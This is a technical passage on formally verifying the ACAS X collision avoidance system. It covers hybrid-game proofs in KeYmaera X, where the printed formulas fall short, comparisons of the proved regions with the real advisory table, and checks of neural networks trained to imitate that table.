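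Such a design is called event-triggered, and Prebet and Platzer note that it assumes continuous sensing. Ordinary software checks its sensors at intervals, so it has to act before the threshold, with a margin that allows for the longest interval between checks. This makes the proof harder.

Models 5 and 7 contain one more choice. Before choosing a_o, the ownship chooses an estimate c_o of the intruder's acceleration, and the intruder can then move only if its acceleration a_i satisfies −c_o < a_i < c_o. The estimate may be the worst case c, a limit that the two pilots agree on, or a guess that the ownship revises when the intruder exceeds it. But the printed game requires only that c_o be at least 0. If the ownship chooses 0, no acceleration satisfies the condition, so the aircraft can never move and the ownship wins. The strategy in the proof instead takes c_o = c, which makes the result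 relevant to an intruder that can accelerate at up to c.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer found the regions and strategies by hand. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), which Mitsch and Platzer co-wrote, automates this kind of search. For each decision point in a game, its algorithm computes a formula for states from which the player can still win. The player may then make any choice that leads to a winning state at the next decision point. This gives a family of winning strategies, from which a controller could pick the one with the gentlest maneuver.

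The table below compares the seven models. Where the last column lists more than one acceleration, the first applies short of the target and the second on target. A third, if listed, applies at or beyond the upper limit.

| Model (theorem) | Time horizon | Intruder may change | Region | Ownship's acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3.2) | Unlimited | Nothing | Safe indefinitely | w·a_lo; 0 |
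| 2 (4.1) | Unlimited | Vertical speed | Same as Model 1 | w·(a_lo + c); w·c |
| 3 (5.2) | Unlimited | Closing speed | Safe at every closing speed up to v_max | w·a_lo; 0 |
| 4 (6.3) | Up to ε | Nothing | Two-sided | w·a_lo; 0; 0 |
| 5 (7.1) | Up to ε | Vertical speed | Same as Model 4 | w·(a_lo + c); 0; −w·c |
| 6 (8.2) | ε, then a safe follow-up | Nothing | Safeable | w·a_lo; 0; 0 |
| 7 (9.1) | ε, then a safe follow-up | Vertical speed | Same as Model 6 | w·(a_lo + c); 0; −w·c |

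## Judging what the proofs cover

Cleaveland and colleagues proved all seven theorems in KeYmaera X. For each model they wrote a tactic, a script that specifies which rules the prover applies and in what order. They report the length of each script and the time the prover took to check it. The last two columns show how much of that time was spent on questions about real-number inequalities, first for all attempts and then for the successful ones.

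| Model | Tactic steps | Total time (s) | Arithmetic, all attempts (s) | Arithmetic, successful attempts (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 196 | 35 | 30 | 26 |
| 3 | 242 | 35 | 29 | 23 |
| 4 | 540 | 112 | 97 | 79 |
| 5 | 724 | 319 | 298 | 177 |
| 6 | 3,402 | 1,786 | 886 | 279 |
| 7 | 2,782 | 1,404 | 1,163 | 247 |

All seven checks together take about an hour. Arithmetic takes most of that time because Mathematica's worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Games make the arithmetic harder because they add variables for the intruder and alternate "for every intruder acceleration" with "there is an ownship acceleration". The team therefore simplified much of the arithmetic by hand. They treated upward and downward advisories separately, discarded irrelevant assumptions and supplied the acceleration from the winning strategy so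 that Mathematica did not have to search for one.

Model 6 has the longest proof, even though its intruder flies straight, because its safeable region creates a great many cases. Learning to control those cases helped the team write a shorter proof script for Model 7. Failed attempts took up more than three quarters of the arithmetic time for Model 7, so better heuristics could probably shorten the check.

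A long script does not make the result less reliable, because a faulty script can fail to produce a proof but cannot make the prover's core accept a wrong one. According to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's web page *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems*, all the reasoning on which the prover's soundness depends is in this core, which has about 2,000 lines of code. Mathematica's answers are an exception, because they come from outside the core.

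### Putting numbers on the conditions

At the usual values, Model 7's condition a_up > a_lo + 2c limits the intruder's acceleration c to less than g/8. The theorem therefore does not cover an intruder whose pilot is following an ordinary advisory, since ACAS X's designers assume that such a pilot accelerates at g/4 or more. With the g/3 used for strengthened advisories, the limit on c drops to g/12.

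To allow an intruder that accelerates at g/4, a_up would have to exceed 3g/4. After three seconds, a pilot on the upper path would be about 109 ft higher and climbing at 4,300 ft/min, which makes a reversal harder still. Model 2 has no upper path and can allow the same intruder. However, its pilot must accelerate at slightly more than g/2, and every advisory must be safe indefinitely.

The pilot in these theorems also has to maneuver harder than the pilot ACAS X was designed for. In the earlier CL1500 example, suppose the aircraft start just over 4,940 ft apart and the pilot does the least the advisory permits, climbing 100 ft in about 5.6 s. If the intruder accelerates upward at g/10, it climbs about 50 ft in that time. The aircraft are then 500 ft apart horizontally and 50 ft vertically, which is an NMAC, even though the advisory passed the test and the pilot complied with it in the ordinary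 way. Theorem 4.1 guarantees only that a better maneuver existed, in this case one with an initial acceleration of 0.35g, and an ACAS X advisory gives the pilot a target vertical speed rather than an acceleration.

None of the seven models includes a pilot delay, although the designers allow up to five seconds for an ordinary advisory. If the pilot in the example flies level for five seconds before responding, the intruder covers another 4,000 ft and the safe distance rises to about 8,940 ft. In the 2016 proof's worst case, she accelerates the wrong way at g/2 throughout the delay. She would then need about 45 s from the advisory to get 100 ft above a level intruder, and the safe distance would be about 36,200 ft, or six nautical miles. Jeannin and colleagues give seven nautical miles as the upper end of the range for a typical encounter. An intruder that maneuvers during the delay would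 increase the safe distance further, and the games paper gives no region for that case.

No model lets the intruder change both its vertical speed and its closing speed in the same encounter. Cleaveland and colleagues did not add horizontal maneuvers to the safeable model, leaving that for future work.

### The formulas as printed

Some details of the printed formulas weaken the result.

The ownship can win Model 7's game by setting its estimate c_o to 0, so the model's formula is true even for a useless safe region, as long as the region excludes states that are already NMACs. The evidence that the real region works comes from the proof's choice of c_o = c. If the game required c_o ≥ c, the theorem itself would provide that evidence.

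The game also poorly models an ownship that starts with a lower estimate and revises it. An intruder that exceeds the estimate has made an illegal move, so the game doesn't model the time the ownship would take to notice.

In Models 4 and 6, the pilot chooses her acceleration before every stretch of flight, but in Models 5 and 7 the intruder can take her past a threshold before her next turn. Suppose she is on target with zero acceleration, and the intruder accelerates toward her altitude at g/10 for three seconds after the threshold. Her relative speed falls about 580 ft/min below the target and she ends up about 14 ft below the lower path, a case the strategy in the proof does not allow for.

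The safeable region does not limit the follow-up advisory's target vertical rate. If the intruder is climbing at 2,000 ft/min, a follow-up with a relative target of 1,500 ft/min would require the ownship to climb at 3,500 ft/min or more, well beyond the strongest ACAS X climb advisory. Jeannin and colleagues found a similar case in the ACAS X table. The ownship was already descending at 2,000 ft/min, and the table's advisory was to maintain that rate. The strongest available follow-up, a descent at 2,500 ft/min, came too late to prevent an NMAC. A test with no limit on the follow-up could wrongly count such a state as correctable.

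The printed formulas may not match the ones KeYmaera X checked. In Models 3 to 6, the printed starting conditions set no minimum for a_max, the ownship's greatest acceleration. The formulas are therefore false, because an ownship with too small an a_max has no permitted move that wins. A sound prover could not have proved them, so the checked versions presumably contain the missing condition and may differ in other ways. According to the article, the models and proofs are in a public GitHub repository of LS Lab, Platzer's research group, where a reader can compare them with the printed formulas.

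### From the regions to the real table

A proof about regions does not show that ACAS X's advice lies within them. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked this directly for the earlier regions in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They evaluated the advisory at all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the table in run 13, a development version, and counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and another advisory would have passed.

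Counterexamples made up 2.3% of the points with a three-second pilot delay and 2.4% with no delay. The remaining points are not all safe, because some have no advisory that passes. The 2016 version of the comparison had 10 to 14 billion such points. It ran the permanent test only on about 196 billion points where no advisory was in force, and its roughly 15 billion counterexamples were nearly 8% of those.

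In one counterexample from 2015, an advisory creates the danger. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min, and the intruder is 1,200 ft above it, descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing slowly, at 180 ft/s. If both carry on, they cross in altitude long before they meet horizontally, and they pass about 1,000 ft apart vertically. But the table issues an advisory not to climb. The ownship's pilot levels off, and about 22 seconds later the intruder passes 67 ft below her. The team traced the problem mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the designers began to improve that estimate.

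These comparisons are thorough tests, but they do not prove the table safe. They cover only the grid points, not the interpolated values between them. They also assume perfect sensors and leave out the corrections that ACAS X applies after the table lookup. The 2016 run took eight days on a cluster of ten machines with 48 cores each.

Cleaveland and colleagues report no comparison of this kind for the game regions, but part of the earlier comparison still applies. Model 2 uses the same formula as the 2016 proof for a pilot who responds at once. Wherever the table's advisory satisfied that formula, the pilot also has a winning strategy against an intruder that maneuvers vertically within the limit c. This doesn't apply to "clear of conflict", which the games do not model. Model 3 has a stricter region and would need a new comparison.

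The 2015 team discussed three ways to build the regions into ACAS X: penalizing unsafe advisories when computing the table, penalizing them in flight, or checking the final advisory and replacing it if it fails. The last gives the clearest guarantee, but with a game region the pilot would still have to find the right acceleration.

### Maneuvers chosen in advance

Some of the same researchers had already handled maneuvering intruders differently. In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017) first work out when the two aircraft could be close horizontally. They then give each aircraft a sequence of vertical maneuvers, each with a duration and a range of speeds and accelerations, and compute every altitude the aircraft could reach. The encounter is safe if the two altitude ranges stay far enough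 apart whenever the aircraft could be close horizontally. They proved this test correct in Coq, a general-purpose theorem prover.

Cleaveland and colleagues somewhat overstate their objection that the method requires knowing the intruder's maneuvers in advance, because a maneuver can be as loose as unrestricted vertical flight. But a loose maneuver allows a wide range of altitudes, and an ownship with a plan fixed in advance must avoid all of them. For example, an intruder that may accelerate at g/10 in either direction for ten seconds can end up anywhere in a band about 320 ft tall. In the game, the pilot can instead respond as the vertical gap changes.

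The 2017 method covers things that the games leave out, including turns combined with vertical maneuvers, pilot delay and encounters in which both aircraft follow coordinated advisories. Kouskoulas and colleagues used it to test coordinated advice from a prototype of ACAS X, with both aircraft on straight horizontal tracks. The pilots responded five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after each later one. Of 589,560 states, 29,295 were counterexamples. The team ran these through full simulations of ACAS X, and 3,301 led to NMACs. All 3,301 had closing speeds between 10 and 200 ft/s, so the aircraft stayed close horizontally for a long time. The team concluded that the system's assumptions about how long aircraft can stay this close were flawed, and reported that the designers were addressing the problem.

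Here simulation showed which of the cases that failed a cautious test led to actual NMACs. Simulation can also reveal problems on its own. The ACAS X team used it to independently discover an unexpected "do not climb" advisory that Jeannin and colleagues had found with their regions.

### Neural networks in place of the table

Researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate the score table, because a network needs less storage and runs faster. This raises the same question of whether the advice stays within a proved region. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) answer it in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They start with a proved model that permits a range of control decisions and derive a formula that relates the current state to the decisions allowed there. They then check that the network's output satisfies the formula for every input in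 the safe region. If it does, the safety theorem also applies to the network, with no time limit.

The last step is difficult because the formula has curved boundaries, and fast tools for checking networks accept only straight ones. The team's algorithm divides the inputs into pieces, approximates the curves with straight lines, and tests each apparent violation against the exact formula. For the collision avoidance networks, it produced about 19,000 separate questions, where a naive division could have produced 39 trillion.

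The check covered networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons each, one network for each previous advisory. It considered only an intruder in level flight and left out "clear of conflict" outputs.

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNC (do not climb) | Safe | None | 0.35 |
| DND (do not descend) | Safe | None | 0.28 |
| DES1500 (descend) | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
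| CL1500 (climb) | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| SDES1500 (strengthen descent) | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| SCL1500 (strengthen climb) | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| SDES2500 (strengthen descent) | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| SCL2500 (strengthen climb) | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one unsafe case, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, and the network then tells the pilot to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more. An avoidable NMAC occurs six seconds later. The counts in the table can't be used to rank the networks by danger, because the regions differ in size. The check also uses the permanent test from the 2016 proof, so some of the advisories it rejects might be correctable later.

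That proof assumes an intruder that flies straight and a pilot who responds at once, so the two "safe" results do not extend to the games, even though Model 2 uses the same region. The team checked only inputs with the intruder in level flight, which excludes an intruder that starts to climb or descend. When Teuber and colleagues searched part of the space of climbing and descending intruders, they found counterexamples for the DNC and DND networks as well.

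Mitsch and his co-authors argue that checking the inputs and outputs of a learned controller's network can't by itself establish safety, because it doesn't account for how each decision changes the situation in which the next one is made. They also consider a guarantee that lasts only seconds insufficient for many real systems, such as a car's adaptive cruise control, which has to be safe however long the trip is.

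The same paper contains a first step toward combining networks with games. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind and checked it against a model based on a hybrid game, in which the wind can act as an opponent. The controller performed very well in tests with randomly sampled wind, but it was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. They would like to try their method on more systems, but they report a shortage of neural network controllers that stay safe indefinitely.
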